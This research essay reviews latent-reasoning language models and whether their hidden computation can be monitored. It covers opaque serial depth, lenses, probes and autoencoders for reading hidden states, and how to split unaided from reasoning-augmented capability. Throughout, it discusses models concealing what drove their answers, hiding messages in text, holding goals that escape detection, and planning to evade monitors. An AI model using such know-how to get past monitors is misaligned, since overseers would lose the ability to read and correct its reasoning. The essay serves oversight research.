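Google's DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model based on Gemma 4 26B A4B, turns this into a practical problem. Between revisions, it passes along a draft in ordinary tokens together with a vector for each position, much like the blends in Soft Thinking. Engels and colleagues calculated its depth in both ways, using the automatic calculator:

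| Model | Depth | Compared with Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1× |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1× |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states opaque | 608,016 | 28.6× |

The last figure assumes the maximum of 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third, but the choice between readable and opaque would still affect it far more than anything else in the calculation.

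Engels and colleagues tested this by limiting each vector to tokens with a probability above 3%, and DiffusionGemma did as well as before on their benchmarks. Even at the first revision, over 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at or near the same position in the final text. The model therefore doesn't seem to need much information that people can't read, which supports the lower figure. Engels and colleagues caution that different training, such as extensive reinforcement learning, could make a future model's intermediate states much more opaque.

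Redwood's rule gives DiffusionGemma the high figure regardless of these results. Redwood welcomes this kind of work but doubts that it can fully replace a readable CoT, and expects it to become less effective as models grow. A company wanting a low score for a similar design could use the experiments to argue for the DeepMind approach, so a depth figure means little without a statement of what counted as readable.

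### Depth and actual reasoning

Most of the steps in a depth of 5,160 are additions inside matrix multiplications, not steps of thought. The hypothetical model has about as many layers as DeepSeek V3, and when Detkov and colleagues asked DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models to combine four facts from memory, the models usually failed.

Models can also have depth they don't use. Each continuous thought adds a full forward pass to Coconut's depth, yet the fine-tuned GPT-2 didn't need these thoughts for ProsQA. Huginn gained almost nothing on multiple-choice tests from going beyond 16 loops, although going from 16 to 32 increases its depth from 68 to 132 layers per token. Ordinary transformers may have a similar problem. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) suggest that their findings may help explain the diminishing returns from stacking more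 layers.

Unaided capability can also rise while depth stays the same. Redwood notes that developers can train a model to do in one forward pass what used to take several written steps, without changing its NLS depth. Greenblatt estimates that the unaided maths horizon doubles about every nine months, while Redwood projects that depth will take three to four years to double. The two estimates cover different sets of models, but the difference is large enough to suggest that models are getting better at using the depth they have, an improvement that tracking depth alone would mostly miss.

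The theory behind the measure doesn't provide a sharp threshold either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve certain planning problems that ordinary computers can solve efficiently. But like the theorems of Li and colleagues, these results don't show what happens at realistic sizes, such as whether a sabotage plan needs more than 5,160 or 20,640 steps.

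Using the shallowest circuit also means that a model could work through a long chain of reasoning and still have a low official depth, if some shallow circuit could in theory produce the same outputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that experts may need to restrict the comparison to "natural" or "reasonable" circuits, which would add another judgement to a measure that was supposed to be objective.

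Depth is still useful as a ceiling on hidden serial reasoning. It is calculated from the architecture, so unlike a test of unaided capability, it doesn't depend on elicitation or the model's cooperation. Sheffield and colleagues present NLS depth as a complement to such tests, though the correlation they report is with the number of layers, not with unaided scores. A jump in depth from 5,000 to five million is a good reason to investigate a new design, but it seems much harder to draw conclusions from a change of 20% or even a doubling.

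### Short calculations, changing settings and groups of agents

Redwood's rules also give too high a figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Redwood calls a flaw in its definition. In every layer, the model runs two repetitive normalisation procedures, each with a depth of about 100, which add about 12,200 steps over 61 layers. But each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do any reasoning worth worrying about. Ignoring these procedures shortens the longest path by only 25%, presumably because a different path then becomes the longest.

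One remedy is to let developers exclude such procedures if they can show that the procedures involve little computation. Redwood also suggests weighting each path by how much computation it involves, but hasn't worked out how. Kimi K3 is less clear-cut because its greater depth comes from a form of recurrent attention that does process learned information. Redwood considers this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from ordinary layers.

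Depth can also vary with how an operator runs a model, as with Huginn's adjustable loop count. Redwood Research therefore recommends tracking both the greatest depth used in practice and the greatest depth at which the model still performs well. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* asks whether very little fine-tuning might let a looped model use more loops well. The fall in Ouro's scores beyond four loops doesn't rule this out, because Ouro had no further training at the higher counts. For models with secret architectures, Redwood's wider disclosure proposal suggests reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated the same way.

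A model can also pick up abilities from a deeper one by training on text the deeper model wrote. Developers often train models on other models' text, and Redwood's rule still counts the new model's output as readable. Redwood worries that this training could teach a low-depth model skills it would not have developed by itself, such as hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. It therefore wants companies to state when they use high-depth models to write training text.

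Communication between agents is a bigger gap in this measure. If agents exchange messages in readable text, the text breaks up any long path, so the group is no deeper than its deepest member. If they exchange hidden states, the longest chain through those exchanges determines the depth. But if each agent already reasons in hidden states for as long as the group runs, letting 1,000 of them share those states barely increases the group's NLS depth, because the agents work in parallel. This is true even though the agents can now coordinate without writing anything down.

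Redwood proposes a second measure for this, the largest amount of computation in any group of models that interact without going through readable text. Connecting the 1,000 agents would raise it about a thousandfold. This measure works poorly for single models because an ordinary transformer already does an enormous amount of parallel computation in each forward pass, and larger models do even more. Redwood would prefer developers to avoid high-depth models altogether. If developers do build them, Redwood wants them at least to avoid groups that communicate in hidden states, and it warns that connecting such models may be very easy once they exist.

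## Whether latent reasoning can be read by other means

Opaque serial depth counts a hidden state as unreadable unless someone can show otherwise. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), on detecting misaligned reasoning in continuous-thought models, gives the usual reason, that continuous thoughts have "no inherent textual interpretation". But a developer can copy every hidden state a model produces, and researchers have several ways to work out what a hidden state contains. If any of them worked well enough, a model with a depth of five million might be no harder to oversee than one with a depth of 5,000.

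### Ways to read a hidden state

The simplest method is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist described in 2020. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and puts it straight through the output step, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranking of the whole vocabulary. If the question is 2 × 3 + 1 and "6" ranks near the top halfway through the network, the model may have worked out the product first.

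A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled hidden states. It can detect properties that no single word expresses, but only those that researchers thought to look for. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict from Ouro's hidden states whether its answer will be correct. In early layers they scored 0.40–0.47 on the first loop and 0.59–0.64 by the third and fourth, where chance is 0.28. However, probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.33–0.42 for reasons the author could not find, so some of the first-loop signal may be an artefact. At the earliest layer, a probe trained on the first loop lost 0.18–0.25 when applied to the fourth, so a monitor might need a separate probe for each loop.

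Neither method shows that the model uses what the researcher has found. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) calls logit-lens results "representational rather than causal evidence" and pairs them with interventions, in which the researcher removes, swaps or edits a hidden state and checks whether the output changes as expected.

### Coconut's thoughts and their controls

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* shows why this matters for two continuous-thought methods, Coconut and CODI. CODI trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into continuous thoughts. Earlier researchers had reported finding a branching search in Coconut's thoughts and a kind of scratchpad of intermediate results in CODI's.

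Both patterns also appeared in the control models. A model with pause tokens and no feedback showed the same apparent search as Coconut. A model with feedback but an altered curriculum showed the reverse trend. On arithmetic, the logit lens found correct intermediate results more often in the pause-token model than in CODI. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the written steps less closely later in the solution.

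The next test was to remove the thoughts. All the models in the table are versions of GPT-2.

| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | ProsQA, without | GSM8K, with thoughts | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

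The ProsQA scores agree with the earlier finding by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues that Coconut doesn't need its thoughts there. On GSM8K, though, Coconut loses almost four-fifths of its accuracy without them, so it uses them for arithmetic.

The model with the altered curriculum did better on GSM8K without its thoughts. Its training kept returning to other stages of the curriculum, so it had probably also learned to write out its steps, and probably went back to doing so when the thoughts were removed. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a model with an ordinary written CoT. Removing a model's thoughts can therefore fail to show that it normally uses them, if it has another way to get the answer.

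To check for this, the researchers ran a model on two questions with different answers and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. On ProsQA, copying the latent thoughts had no effect. On GSM8K, in both Coconut and CODI, copying all the latent thoughts together restored the first question's output more than copying anything else did.

This result complicates attempts to read continuous thoughts. On ProsQA, the thoughts look like an intelligible search, but the model doesn't need them. On GSM8K, the model does need its thoughts, but the intermediate results decoded from them don't reliably explain how it gets the answer. The models are tiny by current standards, so the result is more useful for judging what evidence an interpretation needs than for predicting what a large model would do.

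### Reading a looped model one loop at a time

The logit lens applies more naturally to looped models than to ordinary transformers. In an ordinary transformer, it gives the output step a kind of state that step was not trained to read. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* that every loop ends at the same point in the network as the final one, so reading the state at the end of a loop avoids that mismatch.

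The first results on Huginn were discouraging. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer immediately. They compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which first runs the state through Huginn's two closing layers. Which lens produced digits depended on the layer. After the first core layer, the logit lens produced mostly digits, while the coda lens produced words like "answer" and "clarification". After the fourth, the logit lens produced words like "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced digits.

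Lu and colleagues then took 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly and tracked the intermediate result and the final answer through the loops. If the model worked step by step, the intermediate result should have risen up the ranking first. Instead, both rose quickly in the early loops. Their order reversed around the sixth loop, which is puzzling, but there was no clear sequence of steps.

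There may not have been much latent reasoning to find. Huginn never scored above 4.9% on GSM8K without written steps, even with 256 loops. When it wrote out its steps, it scored 24.9% with 64 loops, or 38.1% under more lenient marking.

#### A lens that allows for the remaining layers

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, had more success with a method that Gurnee and colleagues had developed for ordinary transformers. For a hidden state *h* and a target state further on, it measures how a small change in *h* changes the target, averaged over many texts:

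*J* = average of ∂*h*ₜₐᵣ₉ₑₜ / ∂*h*

The researcher then applies the output step to *Jh* instead of *h*, which roughly accounts for the layers in between. Wang and Reid fitted these lenses to Huginn, to the larger Ouro model, and to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer.

One prompt for Ouro mentioned the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop, the lens showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear". "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, appeared in the second loop and remained through the fourth. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of the second loop, but the full answer settled only in the fourth. Huginn got a version of the boot question wrong, and "Italy" hardly appeared in its states.

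Interventions support these readings. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another in the middle of Ouro's reasoning, such as one country with another. Ouro's answer changed to match in 38% of trials when they edited loops two to four, close to the 42% they got with Qwen. Editing only the second loop succeeded in 21%, because later loops often recomputed the original concept from the prompt. Deleting the direction for an unrelated word never changed an answer. The lens therefore finds something the model uses, although most edits failed to change the answer.

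#### When the next word stops changing

Olszowiec and colleagues read the most likely next word from eight looped models after every loop and recorded when it stopped changing. In six of the eight, 76–89% of the words in an answer had settled after the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% had settled by then, and it took 8 to 11 of the model's 16 loops to reach 90%.

A monitor could use this to focus on the few words that change late. But the number of changes was barely higher on the hardest maths problems than on the easiest, so a late change isn't a good sign of difficult reasoning. A model can also settle on "the" in the first loop and use the remaining loops to compute something that affects a later word.

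### Why looped states might stay close to words

The way developers train looped models may make the models' latent reasoning readable. If any loop can be the last, the output step must be able to turn the state after any loop into a sensible word. Ouro's training scores the model's prediction after every loop. Huginn's training scores only the final output, but it varies the number of loops at random, which Wang and Reid think has a similar though weaker effect.

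Their measurements fit this. With the plain logit lens, the most likely word at the end of Ouro's first three loops matched its final choice for 60–92% of tokens. In Huginn, the top word matched the word it later wrote at 15–25% of positions throughout the loops. In Qwen's middle layers, the figure never exceeded 9%.

Ouro and Huginn differ in many other ways, but *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports matched comparisons in small models. Scoring each loop's prediction through its own readout made stored facts almost as readable after the first loop as after the last in all eight configurations tested. Editing the intermediate entity in a chain of facts changed the final answer.

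A looped model could then be easier to inspect than an ordinary one that runs the same number of separate layers. If the state at the end of each loop were readable, a four-loop model would have roughly the opaque serial depth of one loop.

But the states are readable only where training made them readable. In the middle of Ouro's loops, the logit lens gave the right word at 1–7% of positions. A developer who always runs the same number of loops and scores only the last one doesn't train the earlier loops' states to be readable. Even where training does make a state readable, it only pushes that state towards a good guess at the next word, which needn't reveal why the model chose that word.

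### A word is not an argument

All these methods produce a word or a short list of words at each position. A reader who knows the question can easily follow "Boots, Italy, lira". If the list were "monitor, log, wait", the model might be planning to avoid a monitor or to comply with one. A written CoT would usually make clear which, because sentences express how ideas relate.

The Jacobian lens also reduces anything that isn't currently affecting the next word to almost nothing, because *J* measures influence on the target. When Wang and Reid had the models hold lists of 20 words in mind, the lens recovered an average of 2.4 words from Ouro, 1.8 from Huginn and 0.7 from Qwen. They can't tell whether the other words were absent or were present without affecting the next word. This is a serious weakness for detecting scheming, since a model waiting for an opportunity could hold a goal that has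 no effect on most of the words it writes.

#### What DiffusionGemma leaves out of its final text

Engels and colleagues' study of DiffusionGemma is the most thorough test of a latent-reasoning model so far. They showed that the model needs only a few likely words from each intermediate vector. They also tested how well a monitor could use the model's reasoning and answer to infer, for example, whether a change to the prompt had influenced the model. The monitor did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with the ordinary Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought.

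However, DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens, one after another, and the monitoring tests ran over many blocks. Between blocks it reasons in text like an ordinary language model, so the tests could have missed a problem within a block.

Engels and colleagues found one possible example of this. They asked the model to continue a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, but to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It often put the 3 in its draft, used it to calculate later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the final text omits a digit the model needed. They also asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. The draft answer was 9 until the model had filled in the reasoning, and then it changed to 8. The finished text doesn't show that the reasoning came before the final answer.

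The drafts show both of these steps, so a monitor that reads them would have more evidence than one that reads only the final text. It would also have far more to read, so it would cost more to run. The drafts show only what happens between revisions, and Engels and colleagues struggled to get useful results from the logit lens within a single revision.

### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026 to describe hidden states in more than single words. One fine-tuned copy of the model receives a hidden state and writes a passage about it. A second copy receives only the passage and tries to reconstruct the state. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label what the state means.

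A passage can express a relation or a plan that a list of words can't. But a description can allow accurate reconstruction without being true. The writer could encode information in odd word choices that the second copy can decode but people can't, and harder training would reward this more. For this reason, Redwood Research's depth measure doesn't count text from a strongly optimised NLA as readable.

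Engels and colleagues put much of their hope in NLAs if future latent-reasoning models become less transparent, but they still list applying NLAs to DiffusionGemma's intermediate vectors as an open problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs for ordinary transformers. The method may also work on looped models, though the fine-tuned copies would have to learn what a state means at each loop.

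The word-list test can't show whether Redwood is right to predict that reading methods will become less effective as models grow, because it compared three models with different designs. The lens recovered least from Qwen, which has roughly ten times as many parameters as Ouro, but Qwen was also the only model without loops. Wang and Reid attribute the difference to how close each model's states are to words. Testing the prediction would require comparing models of the same design at several sizes.

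### What a reading method would have to show

The most direct requirement, suggested by the DiffusionGemma experiment, is that a model should perform equally well when researchers replace its hidden state with a method's readable version of what it passes on. For a looped model, they could reduce the state at the end of each loop to its few most likely words and see whether the model's scores drop. The test should focus on hard problems, because an average can hide the few cases where the model relies on information missing from the readable version. The readable version also has to make sense to people, since otherwise an NLA would pass even if it wrote in a code that only it could decode.

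A method also has to catch misbehaviour that the written text conceals. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, provide a setting for testing this. They gave the reasoning-tuned Ouro models questions that included the right answer as the user's guess, and told the models to conceal what had determined their answers. A monitor read the chain of thought and judged whether the model had relied on the guess. To score the monitor, they divided its detection rate by a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the guess caused, and capped the result at 100%.

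When the smaller model went from four loops to eight, the monitor's score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. The score changed little on five of the eight tasks, and looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Eight loops is also twice the number used to train Ouro. Still, the logic questions would be a good test of a lens or an NLA. If either could recover the missing guess from the loop states without also reporting guesses that the model had ignored, it would provide information that the text no longer contains.

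That would still be an easy case, because the researchers know what to look for. Engels and colleagues suggest fine-tuning DiffusionGemma to reason strategically between revisions and leave that reasoning out of its answer. An investigator who didn't know the hidden strategy could then try to find it. The trial should include goals that are inactive for most of the text, since the Jacobian lens would probably miss them.

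Finally, the method would have to keep working as training continues. Encouragingly, Wang and Reid got nearly the same results when they repeated their experiments on the version of Ouro tuned for reasoning. But that tuning used worked examples, and reinforcement learning on outcomes could change the hidden states much more. If developers also penalised whatever the method flagged, the model might learn to represent it in a form the method can't detect.

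## Whether unaided and augmented capability can still be told apart

Until a method for reading hidden states passes such tests, overseers depend on the chain of thought and need to know how much a model can do without one. Evaluators use the unaided score to estimate this. A simple argument suggests that the score stops being useful once models reason latently:

1. Evaluators measure unaided capability by preventing a model from writing out its reasoning.
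2. Latent-reasoning models can reason at length without writing.
3. Their unaided scores therefore already include extended reasoning, so the distinction between unaided and reasoning-augmented capability disappears.

An empty reasoning block or a cap on the answer's length stops the model from writing out its reasoning, but doesn't stop it from looping through its layers or producing continuous thoughts.

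Latent models' architectures allow them to reason at length, but actual models vary a lot in how much they do. Huginn could barely solve GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning, Coconut didn't need its latent thoughts for ProsQA, and Nanbeige's two passes hardly count as reasoning at length. Unaided scores were never free of hidden computation either, since *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* found that ordinary frontier models can already compute over filler tokens.

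The conclusion also depends on treating "unaided" as a single property, when it combines two.

### Length and readability

An ordinary transformer does little sequential computation when it answers unaided, and nobody can read that computation. When it writes out its reasoning, it computes for longer and people can read part of the computation. Evaluators could treat the longer computation and the readability as one change because the model had no other way to compute for longer.

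Latent reasoning separates length from readability:

| | Short computation | Long computation |
|---|---|---|
| No readable text | One ordinary forward pass | Many loops or continuous thoughts |
| Readable text | A few written words | A chain of thought |

Forbidding a model from writing out its reasoning no longer guarantees that its computation is short. But an evaluator may be able to shorten the computation by reducing the number of loops or latent thoughts. The evaluator can then still measure the difference between short and long computation, even though long computation no longer has to leave a readable record.

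How readable latent reasoning is depends partly on the monitor. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested whether monitors could tell that a model had relied on a hint in its prompt. Latent reasoning was not always harder to monitor than a written chain of thought. Fine-tuning a monitor on text translations of the latent states closed the gap on maths, but not on question answering.

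### Loop count as a new control

*Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a looped model from Nvidia that gives evaluators such a control. The model's first 16 and last 16 layers run once, and the middle 40 run as many times as the operator chooses. A token therefore passes through 72 layers with one loop and 192 with four.

The one-loop score is meaningful because the model was trained to answer after one loop. For the first 4.5 trillion tokens, the developers ran the middle layers once, as in an ordinary model. They then picked the number of loops at random from one to four, but always kept about a tenth of the parallel copies of the model at one loop.

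The base model could write at most two tokens on MMLU, so its scores there are unaided in the usual sense. It scored 68.2% with one loop, 70.8% with two and 71.2% with four. The four-loop score is only 1.04 times the one-loop score, perhaps because MMLU mostly tests knowledge. The post-trained model averaged 35.2 with one loop and 40.6 with four across 12 benchmarks, including coding and agentic tasks.

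The control has limits. With six or eight loops, which the model never used in training, the base model's scores stayed roughly the same as with four. This doesn't show what the model could do if trained to use eight. During reinforcement learning, Fishman and colleagues also sent harder problems to deeper loops. With four loops, this raised the score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 14.0% to 21.4%. Such training could leave the model with less practice on hard problems at one loop, which would exaggerate how much it gains from looping.

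#### When the low setting is unreliable

The model in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* always makes two passes through its layers. Someone with the weights could stop it after one, but the output layers have never received the intermediate state from that point. A low score could result from this unfamiliar input, so it would be weak evidence of what the model can do in one pass.

Coconut's multiplier on GSM8K depends heavily on the baseline. It is 2.1 against a model trained only on answers, and 1.6 against a model that went through the same curriculum with nothing in place of the thoughts. Removing the thoughts from a trained Coconut model gives 4.6, but that model had learned to rely on them, so this figure probably reflects the disruption more than the value of latent reasoning.

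Training a separate model for each loop count avoids this problem. *LoopCoder-v2* trained four coding models of seven billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens each, and tested each model with the loop count used in its training. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the models scored 43.0% with one loop, 64.4% with two, 27.6% with three and 22.4% with four.

Performance falls after two loops because this design, to run loops in parallel, gives each later loop the previous token's state instead of the current token's. The paper finds that this mismatch reduces performance by about the same amount on every loop, while the benefit of each added loop shrinks. The result may not apply to other looped models, but it means an evaluator can't assume that the highest loop count gives the highest score. The method is also expensive, and because it compares different models, it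 doesn't show what one particular model gains from its loops.

The Full-bandwidth Transformer has a simpler control, since an operator can turn off its latent feedback. Wang and colleagues trained it to work without that feedback too. Turning feedback on raised its GSM8K score slightly, and processing the prompt a second time with feedback raised it further, to 73.1%. But the model wrote out its solutions in all three cases, so none of these scores measures its unaided capability.

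No low setting is standard across models either, since one loop means 72 layers in Dory and 24 in the smaller Ouro model. Outsiders may also be unable to change the number of loops in a closed model.

### Two multipliers for one model

If evaluators can control latent computation, they can split the reasoning multiplier into two parts. Let *a* be the score with no text and as little latent computation as possible, *b* the score with no text and as much latent computation as the model can use, and *c* the score when the model can also write. Then

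*c* / *a* = (*b* / *a*) × (*c* / *b*)

The unreadable multiplier, *b* / *a*, measures the gain from latent reasoning. The readable multiplier, *c* / *b*, measures the further gain from written reasoning. The table applies both multipliers to three invented models on a test of planning around a monitor.

| Model | *a* | *b* | *c* | Unreadable multiplier | Readable multiplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
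| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 70% | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Continuous thought | 20% | 65% | 70% | 3.25 | 1.08 | 3.5 |
| Looped | 10% | 40% | 75% | 4.0 | 1.9 | 7.5 |

The ordinary model and the continuous-thought model have the same gap between their lowest and highest scores, so an evaluator who looked only at those scores would treat them alike. But the ordinary model has to write out its reasoning to get from 20% to 70%, while the continuous-thought model reaches 65% without writing anything.

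The looped model has by far the highest total and the highest unreadable multiplier, but it does worse without text than the continuous-thought model. Its multiplier is high partly because it starts at only 10%. For oversight, *b* matters more than either multiplier. The difference between *b* and *c* measures how much depends on writing. It is 50 points for the ordinary model, 35 for the looped model and five for the continuous-thought model.

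A standard unaided test leaves latent computation running, so for these models it measures *b* and no longer measures reasoning in a single ordinary forward pass. It still measures what concerned overseers, which was how well a model could reason without its reasoning being read.

### Substitutes or complements

In the comments on Arike's post, nostalgebraist asks whether latent and written reasoning "behave more like substitutes or complements". Monitors will have less to read if latent reasoning replaces written reasoning, but a developer may want more of both if they reinforce each other.

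Anyone claiming that loops and writing are complements needs to specify whether gains are measured in percentage points or as ratios, because the choice can change the conclusion. Suppose the looped model in the example scores 35% with text but only one loop. Writing adds 25 points with one loop (10% to 35%) and 35 points with four (40% to 75%), so loops seem to make writing more useful. But writing multiplies the score by 3.5 with one loop and by only 1.9 with four, so loops seem to replace some of its benefit.

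#### What the theory allows

The clearest case that loops can substitute for written tokens is a proof by Zhou and Lu (2026) in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*. They construct a looped transformer that can do the same computation in either form. With *L* loops, each token covers *L* steps of the simulated computation, so the text is *L* times shorter. A calculation that takes 1,000 tokens without looping would take 250 with four loops, and a reader would see only every fourth step.

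Zhou and Lu call the loop count an exchange rate between text and internal computation. Their construction assumes that the model starts with the right contents in its cache, and the model's tokens represent the states of a simple machine rather than English text. They label every lesson for real language models as conjecture, including the idea that a model may struggle to learn the steps between written tokens because ordinary next-token training doesn't supervise them.

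Latent and written steps are not always interchangeable. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) proves that each has an advantage on certain problems.

Latent reasoning has the advantage when many of a problem's operations can run at the same time, as when a circuit adds a list of numbers in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, until one total remains. In Xu and Sato's constructions, a written CoT does one operation per step, so the number of steps depends on the total number of operations. Latent reasoning does a whole round of operations at once, so the number of iterations depends on the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before.

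Their general result uses the class TC^*k*, the problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve with depth proportional to log^*k* *n* for an input of length *n*. With a number of iterations proportional to log^*k* *n* and enough numerical precision, latent reasoning can solve exactly the problems in TC^*k*. A written CoT with the same number of steps can't go beyond TC^(*k*−1). This separates the two methods only if TC^(*k*−1) and TC^*k* differ, which nobody has proved.

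Xu and Sato also trained small models on four tasks of this kind.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine a sequence of 64 operations | 0.8% | 100.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Find whether two points in a network connect | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.0% | 100.0% |
| Evaluate an arithmetic expression | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| Find the cheapest way to edit one string into another | 72.9% | 90.7% | 76.5% | 94.8% |

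On the task with 64 operations, the looped model failed with four loops and succeeded with six, the number needed to combine the operations repeatedly in pairs. But a loop and a written step require different amounts of computation, because each loop processes the whole sequence again, while a written step processes one new token and reads the rest from the cache. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take comparable time on modern hardware. Their theory lets the model grow with the problem, whereas a real model has a fixed size and can track only a limited number of branches.

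Written reasoning has the advantage on problems that call for random sampling, such as estimating how many combinations of true and false inputs satisfy a logical formula. A model that picks its tokens at random can try many cases and estimate the total from the results. The latent steps in Xu and Sato's model are deterministic, so they can't carry out this kind of method. Under another unproved assumption, some problems have no deterministic method that works as well.

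Written reasoning's advantage at approximate counting gives overseers little reassurance, because a model planning sabotage would benefit more from searching a network of options, which latent reasoning does efficiently. The advantage also depends on the latent steps being deterministic, and a developer could add randomness to them.

Storage may be a more lasting reason for models to write out their reasoning. In the same comment thread, nostalgebraist points out that recurrent depth has to fit intermediate results into a hidden state of fixed size, whereas writing adds a new position for each result, which the model can look up later. A task that produces thousands of results before combining them could therefore still need text. The argument is informal, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, and it applies less to continuous thoughts, which take up new positions as written tokens do but aren't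 readable.

#### Evidence from longer and shorter traces

On four agentic benchmarks, Dory generated 1.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per attempt with one loop as with four. Fishman and colleagues attribute the shorter outputs with four loops to computation moving into latent space. The difference is much stronger evidence that latent computation substitutes for generated tokens than the small reductions Wang and colleagues found with latent feedback.

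With four loops, each token passes through 2.7 times as many layers as with one, so even where the text was 2.5 times shorter, generating it meant running slightly more layers overall. A trace can therefore get shorter while the computation behind it increases.

A shorter trace doesn't prove that the missing reasoning happened in the loops. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and uses fewer tokens to correct them, and Dory also got better at its tasks with more loops. A clearer test would compare traces only on problems that the model solves at both settings, then check whether the shorter ones leave out necessary steps or just failed attempts.

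*LoopCoder-v2* reports evidence in the other direction. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the standard one-loop model scored 27.4%, the two-loop model 35.4%, and a version of the two-loop model fine-tuned to write out its reasoning 62.3%. The paper says that written reasoning doesn't help the one-loop model on these tasks, and calls the combination of looping and written reasoning "super-additive" because the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. However, it compares models with and without written reasoning only at two loops, and the reasoning model also had extra fine-tuning, so the results support using both methods but don't establish how much of the gain comes from combining them.

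Huginn is a more extreme example because its loops did very little for its GSM8K performance unless it could write out its reasoning. The loops therefore mainly improved each written step. This is the best case for monitoring, since a stronger model still has to write out its reasoning.

On a fixed task, loops can replace text, but a developer who wants the strongest possible model can still use both. So a long CoT doesn't guarantee a low *b*. A model might write thousands of tokens on the hardest problems and still be able to plan how to evade a monitor without writing any.

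### Whether a larger ordinary model would do the same

Raschka objects that none of this is specific to looping. Adding ordinary layers also increases the computation before each token, as adding loops does, and he argues that scaling up a model would have the same effect on its written reasoning. His example compares GPT-5.6 Luna with the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a Chinese translation of his longer article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is less interpretable.

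The objection is convincing for models with two or three loops, which have about as much depth as some existing ordinary models. An overseer who worried only about loops would also miss gains in ordinary models, which are getting better at using their depth, as the growth in Greenblatt's unaided maths horizon suggests. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) adds that very large models may learn to imitate the results of reasoning by training on outputs that originally required it.

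But ordinary scaling adds depth slowly, by about 22% a year on Redwood's estimate, while a developer can add much more at once with loops or continuous thoughts. Larger ordinary models don't always make up the difference. *SanSi* (2026) compared a looped model with Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model with about three times as many parameters, after training both the same way on puzzles that require a fixed number of dependent steps.

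In one kind of puzzle, each person says that another tells the truth or lies, and the model decides whether the last person is truthful. The paper counts a chain length as within the model's reach if accuracy is at least 75% at that length and every shorter one. The looped model reached three steps after one loop, six after two and 11 after four, although its longest training chain had eight. Across both puzzles in the test, Qwen3.5-4B scored more than 20 points lower than the looped model. With four times as much training, it was still at chance on chain lengths it hadn't trained on.

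Qwen3.5-4B nevertheless scored 1.8 points higher on a broader mix of tasks. So two models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in how far they can reason without writing. Arike's preference for the model with the weakest forward passes depends on being able to find such differences. The puzzles were designed to isolate sequential steps, where looping should help most, so they don't show that looping helps more than extra parameters do in general.

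### Comparing gains on the same index

Redwood Research proposes comparing unaided and overall gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so ratios of its values would mean little. The comparison would therefore use the number of points that a change adds to each score, measured against the historical trend. Outside evaluators would verify the result.

There is little public data on the trend. Watts and Sokol state that unaided capability grew about half as fast as capability with a CoT for years, until GPT-6 Astra broke the pattern. They cite other work for this and provide no measurements of their own. The table shows what the one-half figure, if correct, would imply for three invented changes.

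| Change | Overall gain | Expected unaided gain | Actual unaided gain | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger ordinary model | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points | 0 |
| Latent reasoning that mostly replaces text | 6 points | 3 points | 9 points | 6 points |
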